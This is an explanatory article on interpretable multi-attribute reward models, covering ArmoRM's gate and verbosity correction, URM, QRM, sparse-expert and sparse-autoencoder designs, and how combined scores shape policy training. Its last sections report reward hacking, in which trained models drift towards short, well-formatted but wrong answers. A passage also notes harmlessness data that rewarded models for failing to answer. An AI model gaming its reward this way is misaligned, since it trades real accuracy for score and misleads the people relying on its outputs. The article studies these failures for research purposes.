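| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 |

Training ran for 10,000 steps of 1,024 pairs each, or roughly ten passes through the data. With the features saved in advance, training took Wang and colleagues less than ten minutes on one GPU.

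The gate takes little compute to train, but it is complex. Going by the published layer sizes, the gate, which sets the tradeoffs between attributes, has about 6.3 million coefficients. That is about 80 times as many as the nineteen heads that score the attributes, which have about 78,000 in total. An outsider can see the weights the gate produces for a given prompt but can't read off the rule that produced them.

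Because the weights are positive, ArmoRM also can't directly reward simple language, even when the prompt asks for an explanation a child could follow. The gate can at most bring the weight on complexity close to zero.

### How verbosity gets a negative weight

Most of the heads' scores correlated strongly with verbosity. If the gate simply added them up with positive weights, the combined score would favour wordy answers too. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract some of the verbosity score from each attribute score before the gate's weights apply:

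ri' = ri − λi r_verbose

Here r_verbose is the score from the HelpSteer verbosity head. They chose each λi so that, across UltraFeedback, the corrected score ri' has no correlation with verbosity. They used Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the scores and ignores the size of the gaps. The combined score is

R = g1 r1' + ... + g19 r19'

Substituting the correction and collecting the verbosity terms gives

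R = g1 r1 + ... + g19 r19 − (λ1 g1 + ... + λ19 g19) r_verbose

So every attribute other than verbosity keeps its gate weight. The final weight on verbosity is its gate weight minus the sum in brackets, and this can be negative even though no gate weight is. Taken literally, the correction gives the verbosity head a λ of 1, which cancels its gate weight. The final weight is then negative whenever the other heads' terms in the sum add up to a positive number.

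A made-up case with three heads shows the arithmetic:

| Attribute | Gate weight | λ | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Correctness | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Verbosity | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 − 0.12 − 0.03 − 0.1 = −0.15 |

If the gate swapped the weights on helpfulness and correctness, the penalty on verbosity would shrink from 0.15 to 0.12. The size of the penalty therefore depends on which other attributes the gate gives more weight, as well as on how wordy answers tend to be.

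ArmoRM removes the effect of a predicted verbosity rating, rather than the effect of token count as ODIN does. HelpSteer's raters judged verbosity against what the prompt called for, so a long answer to a question that needs one should be penalized less. But the λ values are the same for all prompts, and Wang and colleagues set them on one dataset. Like other corrections based on a pooled correlation, this one can leave a preference for wordiness among answers to the same prompt.

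### Splitting the gap between two answers

The most useful property for an audit follows from the gate's position before the answer. Two answers to the same prompt always get the same weights. Writing w for the final weights, the gap between the answers is

R(A) − R(B) = w1 [r1(A) − r1(B)] + ... + w19 [r19(A) − r19(B)]

Each attribute contributes one term, and the terms add up to the whole gap. This wouldn't hold if the gate also took the answer as input. The weights for A and B could then differ, and part of the gap would come from the change in weights rather than from differences in the attribute scores.

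This example applies the final weights from the made-up case to two answers, A and B. A is slightly more helpful and much wordier. The last two columns show A's lead over B, so negative terms favour B.

| Attribute | Score of A | Score of B | Term from raw scores | Term from corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.70 | 0.66 | +0.024 | −0.024 |
| Correctness | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | −0.012 |
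| Verbosity | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.060 | 0 |
| Total | | | −0.036 | −0.036 |

B wins by 0.036. With the raw scores, A leads on helpfulness and ties on correctness, but loses because of its verbosity. An auditor can see that A would have won without the verbosity term.

The last column applies the gate's weights to the corrected scores instead. The total is the same, but A loses on helpfulness and correctness, and verbosity contributes nothing. Both accounts are exact, because the correction can be applied to either the weights or the scores. A statement such as "A lost on correctness" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which scores it refers to. ArmoRM's model card applies the correction to the weights, as in the first account.

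### The model card's example

ArmoRM's model card, *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model*, works through one prompt from HelpSteer's validation set. It asks for synonyms for "beautiful", and the answer is a bare list of nine words, with "Stunning" in it twice. The HelpSteer heads came fairly close to the human ratings:

| Attribute | Predicted rating | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.78 | 3 |
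| Correctness | 2.86 | 3 |
| Coherence | 3.48 | 4 |
| Complexity | 1.38 | 2 |
| Verbosity | 1.30 | 2 |

All five predictions are too low, by between 0.1 and 0.7 points. One example can't establish how accurate the heads are in general.

The model card also lists the three largest final weights for this prompt, ignoring signs:

| Attribute | Final weight |
|---|---|
| Code complexity | 0.199 |
| Verbosity | −0.109 |
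| Instruction following (UltraFeedback) | 0.079 |

For this prompt, a difference in the code-complexity score changes the combined score about 2.5 times as much as an equal difference in instruction following. If two answers tie on everything else, the less verbose one scores higher. The predicted verbosity rating of 1.30 is 0.36 on the heads' 0-to-1 scale, which lowers this answer's combined score by 0.039. An answer with the top verbosity rating would lose 0.087 more than one with the bottom rating.

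But the prompt has nothing to do with code. The weight doesn't show that ArmoRM mistook a vocabulary question for a programming task, or that it gives higher scores to complicated synonyms. The label is also ambiguous, since a high score could mean more complicated code or better handling of complexity.

A more likely explanation is that the gate's training increases the weight on any head whose scores help to predict preferences, whatever its label. The code-complexity head learned from coding answers, so its score for a list of adjectives is an extrapolation. The head may respond to some general feature of good answers that the other heads capture less cleanly. The model card doesn't give this head's score for the list, so it doesn't show what the head responded to.

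A large weight doesn't guarantee a large effect either. If every plausible list of synonyms gets nearly the same code-complexity score, that score will add almost nothing to the difference between two lists, and a head with a smaller weight may determine which one ranks higher. The sixteen weights the model card leaves out are each smaller than the third one in the table, but their sum could exceed that of the three listed. Their total is also unclear because the released model multiplies the gate's weights by a learned constant.

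The model is public, so outsiders can investigate further. The model card includes code that scores two more replies to the same prompt, one a numbered list of fifteen synonyms and the other a refusal, but it doesn't give their scores. Anyone who runs the code can print all nineteen scores for each reply and calculate the terms of the weighted sum. They could then change one property of the list at a time, such as its length or formatting, to see which ones affect the code-complexity score.

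The diagram in the paper shows weights of 0.8 on helpfulness, 0.6 on correctness, 0 on coherence and complexity, and −0.2 on verbosity. These can only be an illustration, since the positive weights add up to 1.4 and a softmax never gives exactly zero. They are also much easier to read than the weights in the model card's example, so the diagram alone gives a misleading impression of how readable the weights are.

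### Results with and without the gate

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model that supplied its backbone. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate, because the heads, training data and verbosity correction were also new, and the June 2024 preprint doesn't include one that does.

The version published at a conference that November includes the missing test, in which Wang and colleagues replaced the gate with weights that stay the same for every prompt. They learned these weights in the same setup, with the same heads and correction.

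| Version | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Older test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone's original single score | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 74.9 |
| Nineteen heads, fixed weights | 84.9 | 99.4 | 62.3 | 90.2 | 92.5 | 75.3 |
| Nineteen heads, gate | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |

Letting the weights vary accounts for 4.1 of the 5.4 points. It brought an 8-billion-parameter model within 0.3 points of NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter model and well above GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 84.2 as a judge.

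Most of the improvement came in hard chat (up 14.5 points) and reasoning (up 4.8). Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the gate helps with complex and subtle cases. Their main argument for a gate was that dangerous prompts need a larger weight on safety, yet the safety score rose by only 2 points. The score for ordinary chat fell by 2.5.

Some algebra helps explain why fixed weights added so little. Since all the heads read the same features f, a weighted sum of them is

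w1 (a1 · f) + ... + w19 (a19 · f) = (w1 a1 + ... + w19 a19) · f

The right-hand side is a single linear head, so if the weights are fixed, one retrained output layer on the same backbone could rank answers in any way the nineteen heads can. The gate in effect gives ArmoRM a different output layer for every prompt, which is also why Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, found no single direction in the network's features that represents ArmoRM's score.

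The test therefore shows that an output layer that adapts to the prompt is more accurate than one that doesn't, but not that named attributes are the reason. Wang and colleagues didn't try a gate over nineteen unlabeled heads, trained only on preferences, which might have been as accurate.

The version in the middle row of the table applies the same nineteen weights to every prompt, so anyone could see its tradeoffs in a short list and dispute them. That is an advantage for an auditor, though the version's score doesn't reflect it. In mid-2024, choosing this simpler version would have lowered accuracy by 4.1 points. The paper doesn't give the nineteen weights.

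### Whose tradeoffs the gate learns

Wang and colleagues want people to be able to verify, before training a policy on a reward model, that it makes decisions the way humans do. ArmoRM allows some checks that a single score doesn't. An outsider can enter a prompt and read the nineteen weights before any answer exists. They could compare the weights for a thousand medical questions and a thousand requests for weapons to see whether the weight on safety rises when it should. Neither version of the paper includes a table with this kind of comparison.

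A developer who disagrees with the gate's weights can also bypass it and choose the weights directly. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trained small Llama models on preferences derived from equally weighted pairs of ArmoRM's scores, for attributes such as honesty, verbosity and safety.

One objection to the gate is that nobody chose its tradeoffs. It learned them from overall preferences, so its weight on safety reflects how often the safer answer won in data that people and models had labelled for other purposes. The weights also depend on the mix of datasets. If training drew pairs in proportion to dataset size, GPT-4's preferences in UltraFeedback counted about nine times as much as those of HelpSteer's human raters.

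Flaws in the preference data also carry over to the gate. HH-RLHF supplied 157,000 pairs, and Chehbouni and colleagues found that many of the preferred answers in its harmlessness part were harmless only because the model had failed to answer. Such pairs are a poor guide to how much helpfulness to give up for safety.

Some of the preference labels were computed from a formula. Developers turn UltraFeedback's ratings into preference pairs by comparing either the overall scores or the plain averages of four other attributes: instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Labels based on the average weight those four attributes equally, so a gate trained on them partly recovers a choice someone made when preparing the data.

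Learning the weights from a million choices between answers may capture priorities that no one could write down, since people often find it easier to pick an answer than to state a weight. It also avoids NVIDIA's method of tuning the weights to a benchmark. These are reasonable arguments for the weights' accuracy, but they don't make anyone answerable for the weights. An outsider who asks why code complexity got 0.199 can trace the number to the gate and its training data, but won't find a reason for it.

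Neither version of the paper tests interpretability, although the title includes the word "interpretable". All the results are accuracy scores on RewardBench. Wang and colleagues didn't ask people to use the nineteen scores to predict a ranking or detect a bias. They also didn't try the repair from their own thought experiment, in which someone finds that a reward model favours length and shifts its weight to helpfulness. They list the model's size, the single benchmark and the focus on English as limitations, and warn that readable scores could help malicious users find the model's weaknesses, but they don't discuss whether the labels fit what the heads measure.

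### Reading the heads without the gate

Researchers still use ArmoRM's heads as separate measures. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports ArmoRM scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence before and after training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. With equal weights on the training rewards, average helpfulness rose from 55.1 to 78.5, correctness from 55.3 to 77.2 and coherence from 63.4 to 81.0. Helpfulness and correctness stayed within 1.3 points of each other, so reporting both added little, as expected given how closely human ratings of the two agree.

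Li (2025), working in the same project as ArmoRM's developers, replaced the gate with a decision tree that people can read in full. Li took newer Skywork reward models, froze their backbones and fitted five linear heads to HelpSteer2's ratings. The tree uses the differences between two answers' scores to predict which answer people would prefer. It applies up to three successive tests, such as whether the first answer's helpfulness score exceeds the second's by more than a threshold, and reaches one of at most eight end points. Each end point gives the share of training pairs there in which people preferred the first answer.

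The 27-billion-parameter version scored 95.4 on RewardBench, up from 94.3 for the Skywork model it was built on. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 94.5, up from 93.1. High accuracy evidently didn't require a gate by then, although most of it came from the Skywork models, which output a single score and were already far more accurate than ArmoRM.

The same tree applies to every prompt, so an outsider needs to check the decision rule only once. In the larger model, the tree begins with differences in helpfulness as small as 0.03, and it predicts the winner with more than 85% confidence once the gap is substantial. The rule is easy to follow but not very informative, because HelpSteer2's helpfulness rating is already an overall judgment of the answer. Using it to explain a preference amounts to saying that people preferred the answer they would have rated higher. The tree also needs two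 answers, which makes it awkward for training methods that require a score for each answer alone.

Li also collected preferences from about 30 language models on HelpSteer2's pairs and fitted a decision tree to each model's choices, using the human attribute ratings as inputs. The trees for people and for GPT-4o both split first on helpfulness and then on correctness. The tree for Llama 3.1 8B split first on verbosity.

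## After ArmoRM: URM, QRM, sparse experts and SARM

ArmoRM's heads give scores but don't indicate how reliable those scores are. Two designs from autumn 2024, URM and QRM, kept the named attributes and added a measure of uncertainty to each. Two later designs dropped labelled attributes. They learn the parts of the score during training, and researchers name the parts afterwards. IntelliReward, from 2026, adds up three yes-or-no scores.

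### URM: a mean and a spread for each attribute

*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) predicts two numbers for each of the five HelpSteer2 attributes, a mean μ and a standard deviation s, which describe a bell curve of likely ratings.

A developer can use the spread to discount an unsure score. Suppose two answers get these made-up correctness predictions, and the developer subtracts half the spread from each mean:

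| | Mean | Spread | Mean minus half the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3.2 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Answer B | 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.9 |

A has the higher mean, but B ranks first after the discount. They would tie if the developer subtracted a quarter of the spread instead. The discount is therefore another weight that someone has to set by deciding how much risk of error to accept for a likely gain in correctness.

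Lou and colleagues trained the heads in two ways. Maximum likelihood training makes the actual rating h as probable as possible under the predicted curve. Leaving out a constant, the loss for one attribute is

loss = log s + (h − μ)² / (2s²)

A narrow spread lowers the first term but increases the penalty for errors in the mean. If the mean is off by 1 point, the loss is 0.5 with a spread of 1 and 10.9 with a spread of 0.2. The head therefore learns to give a wide spread to answers whose ratings it tends to predict poorly.

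The second method draws a random score from the curve and applies ordinary regression to it. Averaged over many draws, the loss is

loss = (μ − h)² + s²

Here any spread only adds to the loss, so training shrinks it for every answer. Lou and colleagues found that it fell to around 0.01, far too small to describe how much ratings vary. Yet this method gave the best RewardBench scores:

| | Built on Skywork's 2024 reward model | Built on ArmoRM's backbone |
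|---|---|---|
| Original single score | 92.5 | 84.4 |
| Five heads without a spread | 92.0 | 88.3 |
| Five heads with a spread, regression | 92.9 | 89.9 |
| Five heads with a spread, maximum likelihood | 91.7 | 87.6 |

Some of the regression version's lead may come from averaging the parameters of two trained networks, which the maximum likelihood version doesn't do. Lou and colleagues used maximum likelihood for their experiments on uncertainty. But the public model, *URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B*, uses regression, so it gives the more accurate ranking without a meaningful spread.

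The example code on its model card also prints only the combined score. For a question about the output range of a sigmoid node in a neural network, the wrong answer gets 2.33 and the right one gets 12.44. The ranking is correct, but 12.44 is far outside the 0-to-4 scale of the ratings.

The public model combines its five scores with a learned gate, as ArmoRM does, but here the gate hardly matters. Without it, the average over RewardBench's four categories falls from 92.9 to 92.6, and even that difference is doubtful because the gate's training data overlapped with the benchmark. If an auditor asked for fixed weights, the developers could use them with almost no loss in performance.

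### What the uncertainty was good for

A single network may also be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. Lou and colleagues therefore trained three URMs with different random seeds and used the largest gap between their scores as a second measure of uncertainty.

To test both measures on unfamiliar material, they used multiplications such as 233 × 6124. Uncertainty was much higher for these than for answers from HelpSteer2. But the three multiplication answers they list are all correct, so lowering scores for uncertainty would have penalized correct answers. High uncertainty is a sign that the model can't judge an answer well, but the answer may still be good.

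The uncertainty measure did help in training. When URM ranked a policy's answers for iterative DPO, training on all the resulting pairs worked poorly and could even make the policy worse. Training on only the half with the lowest uncertainty produced a better policy than using a reward model that closely matched the starting model. In PPO, the policy won 60.2% of comparisons with its starting model without a penalty for uncertain answers, and did better with one.

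In these experiments, URM's uncertainty was the sum of the five attributes' variances (the squares of their spreads), so doubt about verbosity counted as much as doubt about correctness. The best threshold for the PPO penalty was 50. Ratings between 0 and 4 can't have a variance above 4, or 20 across five attributes, so unless Lou and colleagues had rescaled the ratings, the threshold was higher than any real disagreement between raters could reach. The uncertainty score worked as a warning signal, but readers shouldn't take it as an estimate of how far raters would differ. *RewardUQ* (2026) sets a stricter standard, that a reward model's confidence bounds should match the true probabilities that people prefer one answer to another.

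### QRM: a whole distribution for each attribute

A bell curve has one peak, so it can't represent the ratings of an answer that half of raters would love and half would reject. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) predicts quantiles instead. The 5% quantile, for example, is the value that 5% of ratings fall below.

QRM uses ArmoRM's backbone and its nineteen attributes. For each attribute it predicts nineteen quantiles, from 5% to 95%, which takes 361 linear layers in total. For a quantile τ, a prediction q and a rating h, the loss is

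loss = τ (h − q), if h is at least q

loss = (1 − τ)(q − h), if h is below q

At τ = 0.05, the loss for a prediction that is too high is 19 times the loss for one that is too low by the same amount, so the prediction settles near the bottom of the likely ratings. If half of a group of similar answers were rated 0.1 and the other half 0.9, an ordinary head would predict 0.5 for all of them. QRM's lower quantiles would be near 0.1 and its upper ones near 0.9.

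Dorka presents this as a way to represent people with conflicting values. The training data limits this, since HelpSteer, for example, had only one rater per answer. Dorka leaves it to future work to train on raw, conflicting ratings of the same answer. A wide distribution may therefore mean that people disagree, or only that the backbone's features don't separate good answers from bad ones.

A gate like ArmoRM's weights the attributes, and the combined distribution is the weighted sum at each quantile:

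combined quantile = g1 q1 + ... + g19 q19

This step can hide a conflict between attributes. If an answer is certain to score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, and the two have equal weights, every combined quantile is 0.5. The answer then looks like one that everyone would rate as mediocre. An auditor would have to read the attribute distributions separately to see the conflict.

In Dorka's comparison, QRM scored 91.2 on RewardBench and ArmoRM scored 90.8, though QRM was 1.1 points lower on safety. Lou and colleagues list ArmoRM at 90.4, so QRM's overall lead of 0.4 points is no larger than the difference between these two published scores for ArmoRM.

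The distribution is more useful in policy training, where a developer can penalise answers that might be very bad. Dorka replaced the average score with

U = average of −exp(−λ r)

where r runs over the combined quantiles and a larger λ puts more emphasis on low scores. With λ = 5, an answer that is equally likely to score 0.1 or 0.9 counts the same as one that is certain to score 0.24, although its average is 0.5.

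Dorka trained one policy on this risk-averse measure and another on the plain average. The two policies had similar average scores, but the risk-averse one scored higher in the lowest quarter of the distribution. QRM itself produced those scores, so the experiment shows that the policy responded to the penalty but doesn't show whether people would have found fewer terrible answers.

For someone checking the tradeoff, λ has an advantage over the gate, because it is a single number that applies to every prompt.

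### Sparse experts: separate heads without labels

URM and QRM still need someone to rate each attribute. Other reward models learn several heads from preferences alone, and nobody specifies what each head should measure. These heads are called experts, and a router weights them for each prompt, as ArmoRM's gate does.

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, examined what such experts learn. With ordinary training, the router gave all of them nearly equal weight and their scores were similar, so there was little to tell them apart. The researchers kept the same architecture and data and added three penalties to the loss:

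- The first is high when the router spreads its weight over many experts for a single prompt.
- The second is high when the router uses some experts much more than others across a batch of prompts. Without it, one expert could take over everything.
- The third is high when two experts' score gaps between the chosen and rejected answers are correlated.

They first trained models with five experts on answers from Reddit. The prompts came from academic, professional, cooking and fiction forums, but the training data didn't include these category labels. They then trained models with 20 experts on a general preference dataset. "Purity" in the table is the share of an expert's 50 most strongly routed prompts that come from its main category. An expert's lead is its accuracy on its own kind of prompt minus the average accuracy of all the experts on those prompts.

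| | One head | Ordinary experts | Sparse experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit: accuracy | 70.7% | 72.9% | 70.2% |
| Reddit: purity | – | 60.8% | 84.8% |
| Reddit: expert's lead, in points | – | −0.4 | 5.6 |
| General data: accuracy | 83.5% | 84.8% | 83.8% |
| General data: expert's lead, in points | – | 0.1 | 15.1 |

The experts became easier to tell apart, but accuracy fell by 2.7 points on Reddit and 1.0 on the general data. These drops are roughly as large as the gains ordinary experts had made over a single head. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss on Reddit mainly to the router, which often doesn't give the most weight to the best expert for an academic or professional question.

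A language model named the experts in the general model by reading the 20 prompts with the largest weight for each expert and describing what those prompts had in common. One expert handles competition maths and another handles requests for a summary. Some names overlap, and three of the 20 experts cover harmful requests. Another language model then judged whether new prompts fitted each description. Its judgments correlated with the router's weights at 0.38 on average, compared with 0.29 for ordinary experts. Five human annotators found the groups of prompts significantly more coherent with the penalties, but didn't rate the descriptions significantly higher.

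Wang and colleagues also changed the router's weights by hand, using a dataset in which the better answer depends on which of 40 attributes the user cares about. They took the pairs that the model ranked wrongly without the expert linked to an attribute, then gave that expert all the weight. This corrected more than 60% of these rankings. Randomly chosen experts also changed many rankings, so choosing an expert by its role accounts for only part of the effect.

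### What an expert rewards

These names describe which prompts an expert handles. They don't reveal the tradeoff it makes there: an expert for legal questions could favour citations of statutes, a confident tone or sheer length. The same group raised this objection to its own method two months later, when Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, proposed naming each expert by its contribution to the gap between two answers:

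contribution = router weight × |score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer|

Apart from its sign, this is one term in the sum that breaks down the gap in ArmoRM. For each expert, a language model reads the ten pairs with the largest contributions and describes how the answers the expert favours differ from the others. The researchers also applied the sparsity, balance and diversity penalties to these contributions.

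The new names are much more informative about judgments. One expert favours correcting a false premise over accepting it. Three have the same name, exact adherence to output formats. Two others appear to favour generic or rambling exposition over a direct answer.

The names also fit new examples better. The correlation between a language model's judgments and the quantity each name describes rose from 0.26 to 0.36 on the general data and from 0.34 to 0.42 on Reddit. Accuracy was 0.9 points lower than with the June method on the general data and 1.8 points lower on Reddit.

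An expert with a clear name may still have little effect on the model's choice. Even among the pairs where an expert contributed most, removing it changed the choice in only 1.3% of cases on the general data and 7.2% on Reddit. An auditor who deleted one of the rambling experts might therefore see almost no change.

### SARM: a weighted sum of found features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, looked for parts of a reward model smaller than experts. A language model's activations are hard to interpret because each one usually responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder converts them into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each nonzero number is meant to stand for one recognisable feature.

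It has two halves. The encoder turns a list of activations x into feature strengths z and keeps only the K largest. The decoder tries to rebuild x from them:

z = TopK( E (x − b) )

x′ = D z + b

loss = ‖x − x′‖²

E and D are tables of learned coefficients, and b is a learned offset. Only a few features may be active at once, so the autoencoder must learn to describe each text well with a small set. With Llama 3 8B, it turns 4,096 activations into 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any text.

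Zhang and colleagues trained the autoencoder on 50 million text sequences, using only the activations at the end of each sentence. They wanted features of a whole passage, and autoencoders trained on every token tend to pick up individual words. They then removed the upper half of the language model, froze the encoder and gave each feature one weight:

R = w1 z1 + ... + w65536 z65536

Bradley-Terry training on about 80,000 preference pairs set the weights and adjusted the remaining layers of the language model.

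To name the features, the researchers ran the finished model on RM-Bench, collected passages that activated each feature and asked GPT-4o to describe the pattern. In the extended version, *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), they also asked GPT-4o to rate consistency from 1 (no pattern) to 5 (a clear pattern without exceptions). The table shows four of the named features.

| Name | Weight, in ten-thousandths | A passage that activated it |
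|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +8.0 | A chemistry result in a box |
| Ethical considerations | +7.1 | An offer to answer further questions |
| Derogatory and offensive | −8.3 | A bar joke that calls the customers sausages |
| Harmful actions and advice | −8.8 | Advice to delete evidence of hacking |

The second name seems to overstate what the feature detects, because an offer to answer more questions is a polite ending and has little to do with ethics. If the feature responds to such endings in general, a policy could earn the reward for "ethical considerations" by adding a friendly last line. The extended version acknowledges that the training does not guarantee that features match human concepts.

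Zhang and colleagues chose the feature most closely tied to the safer answers in RM-Bench's safety section and multiplied its weight by a constant. As intended, the scores of correct answers to safety prompts on RewardBench 2 clearly rose, while the scores of all other answers, including wrong answers to the same prompts, stayed about the same. This is better evidence than the feature's name alone because it shows how the feature affects the score. But the test covers only one feature, and a feature chosen this way could respond to the usual wording of a refusal instead of to danger.

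The largest SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, above ArmoRM's 66.5 and the 71.8 of an earlier 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that outputs a single score. Replacing the trained encoder with a random layer of the same size lowered SARM's score to 68.4, so the autoencoder's features helped with accuracy too. The newer Skywork models have since outscored SARM by more than 10 points.

Wang and colleagues got much weaker results when they trained SARM on their general preference data to compare it with sparse experts. Its accuracy was 75.7%, against 83.8% for the experts, and its feature descriptions had a correlation of only 0.09 with the features' activity. Wang and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but the gap is large enough to make SARM's feature descriptions doubtful outside the published examples.

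SARM uses the same weights for every prompt, so an outside auditor can look up any feature's weight once and trace any score exactly. But each answer can have up to 192 active features, and two answers may share few of them, so the auditor may have to read hundreds of small terms to learn why one answer scored higher.

### IntelliReward: three scores with equal weights

Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026), in *IntelliAsk*, built a far simpler reward model for a narrow task, judging the questions that reviewers ask about research papers. IntelliReward gives a yes or no on three criteria:

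- Effort: does answering the question take real thought?
- Evidence: does the question point to specific results or claims in the paper?
- Grounding: is it about this paper's actual content, so that it wouldn't fit almost any other?

The combined score is the number of yes answers, from 0 to 3. The three heads share a frozen 20-billion-parameter language model and were trained on expert annotations of 572 pairs, each with one question and one paper.

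Equal weights are also a value judgment. A thoughtful question without evidence gets the same score as a well-evidenced one that takes no thought to answer. But anyone can see this at once and object to it, because every criterion has the same range and no gate changes the weights from one prompt to the next. This scoring loses detail that URM and QRM keep, since a criterion to which the model assigns a 51% probability counts as much as one at 99%.

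A readable formula also doesn't correct inaccurate scores from the heads. IntelliReward's accuracy was 70% for effort, 76% for evidence and 70% for grounding. Its average was 72%, compared with 53% for GPT-5, which had no training on the task. But in a separate human evaluation of questions from reviewers and three AI models, pass rates averaged only about 29% for effort, 18% for evidence and 29% for grounding. If the test data had a similar mix, a model that always answered "no" would be right 71%, 82% and 71% of the time, at least as often as IntelliReward.

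### Names chosen in advance and names given afterwards

A name chosen in advance comes with a definition and a set of ratings. An outsider can look up what raters meant by "grounding" or by a 4 for correctness, and compare a head's predictions with held-out human ratings. Critics can also challenge the list of names before anyone trains a model, for example because evidence and grounding overlap. The drawbacks are that the ratings are expensive and the list can have gaps, as in HelpSteer2, which has no safety score.

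Naming the parts after training requires only preference pairs, and it can uncover habits that nobody would have put on a rating form, such as the generic exposition that two of the experts seem to favour. Five labelled heads would probably never have exposed this preference. But each name is a language model's summary of the most extreme examples. There is no written definition to check the feature against, and it may respond to something else in ordinary answers, where it is only weakly active.

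Names given after training are also less stable. If a developer retrains URM, the new correctness head predicts the same ratings as before. Retraining sparse experts from a different random start would probably divide the work among them differently, so an auditor would have to name and test all 20 again. Retraining SARM's autoencoder would probably create the same problem, with tens of thousands of features to check.

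## What happens when a language model is trained on the combined score

If every head measures what its name suggests and the weights used to combine the scores are public, an outsider can work out how the reward model ranks any two answers. The outsider still can't tell how the trained policy will balance the attributes, because that also depends on which answers the policy can already write and on how the training algorithm processes the scores.

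### How one attribute pays for another

In this example, a policy works through a maths problem half the time and gives a short, tidy guess the other half. The scores are made up, and each attribute has a weight of 1.

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Conciseness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solution | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Short guess | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.0 |

The guess loses 0.4 on accuracy but gains a total of 1.1 on the other two attributes, so training makes it more likely. In an idealised update with a step size of 1, each step multiplies its odds by e^0.7, or about 2. Its share of answers rises from 50% to 67% after one step and 97% after five. Average accuracy falls from 0.40 to 0.33 and then 0.21, even though accuracy has the same weight as the other attributes. The accuracy weight would have to exceed 2.75 for training to make the guess less likely.

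*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* describes a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on maths with equal weights on accuracy, format and length. Within five training steps, the combined reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Short, well-formatted wrong answers were getting two of the three rewards. In another run, accuracy had a weight of 1.5 and the other two 0.75 each, so a wrong answer with good format and length got the same reward as a correct answer that failed on both. Average accuracy on three test sets fell from 55.9% before training to 45.9% after it.

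Easy attributes also give the policy more to learn from. Many algorithms compare several answers to the same prompt, and a yes-or-no reward teaches nothing if all of them pass or all of them fail. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, give the chance that a group of G answers contains both outcomes, where p is the share of answers that pass:

chance = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

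With four answers per prompt, the chance that the answers don't all get the same reward is 88% for a format reward that half of answers earn, but only 8% for an accuracy reward that 2% of answers earn.

### How often a weighted sum sacrifices an attribute

In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) measured how often training on a combined score improves some attributes while others get worse, which they call cross-objective interference. They count a run as showing interference if one attribute improves while another falls from its peak by more than random noise and more than 15% of its range.

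Their main tests used MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, with three yes-or-no rewards:

- Accuracy: the final answer matches the reference.
- Clarity: the answer is in a box and shows steps, such as numbered items or words like "first" and "then".
- Conciseness: the answer is shorter than the average of all answers written so far in training.

Simple rules compute all three, so errors by a learned reward model can't explain the results.

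Lu and Jiang trained three small models with ten ways of combining the rewards, including a plain sum with equal weights. Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was the only attribute it harmed. The plain sum caused interference in all three models. The other methods caused it only in the two Qwen2.5 models, not in the newer Qwen3 model.

The plain sum also caused interference in other tasks:

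| Task | Attribute that suffered | Peak | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Programming | Programs that pass all tests | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| News summaries | Coverage of the reference summary | 0.24 | 0.05 |

Programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19, and summaries from 44 to about 4. The plain sum caused no interference on grade-school maths or a set of safety prompts, but the safety result means little because the harmlessness score was already 0.999 before training.

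Reinforcement learning can be unstable even with one reward, so Lu and Jiang also trained a model on accuracy alone. It ended at 0.535, compared with 0.359 for training on all three rewards, so most of the loss came from combining them. The conciseness reward probably made the loss worse, because its standard gets stricter as answers get shorter. A model trained on conciseness alone ended up writing two-token answers. A fixed length limit might do less harm.

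### An explanation and a partial remedy

Lu and Jiang explain interference with a formula for the change in attribute m after one small training step of size η:

change in rm ≈ η Cov(rm, R)

Cov(rm, R) = w1 Cov(rm, r1) + ... + wk Cov(rm, rk)

Cov is covariance, which is positive if answers that score above average on one measure tend to score above average on the other. In the made-up example, the covariance between accuracy and the combined score is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × (−0.7) = −0.07, so accuracy falls. An attribute's own weight affects only one term in the sum. The other terms depend on the attribute's covariance with the other attributes in the policy's current answers, which changes during training.

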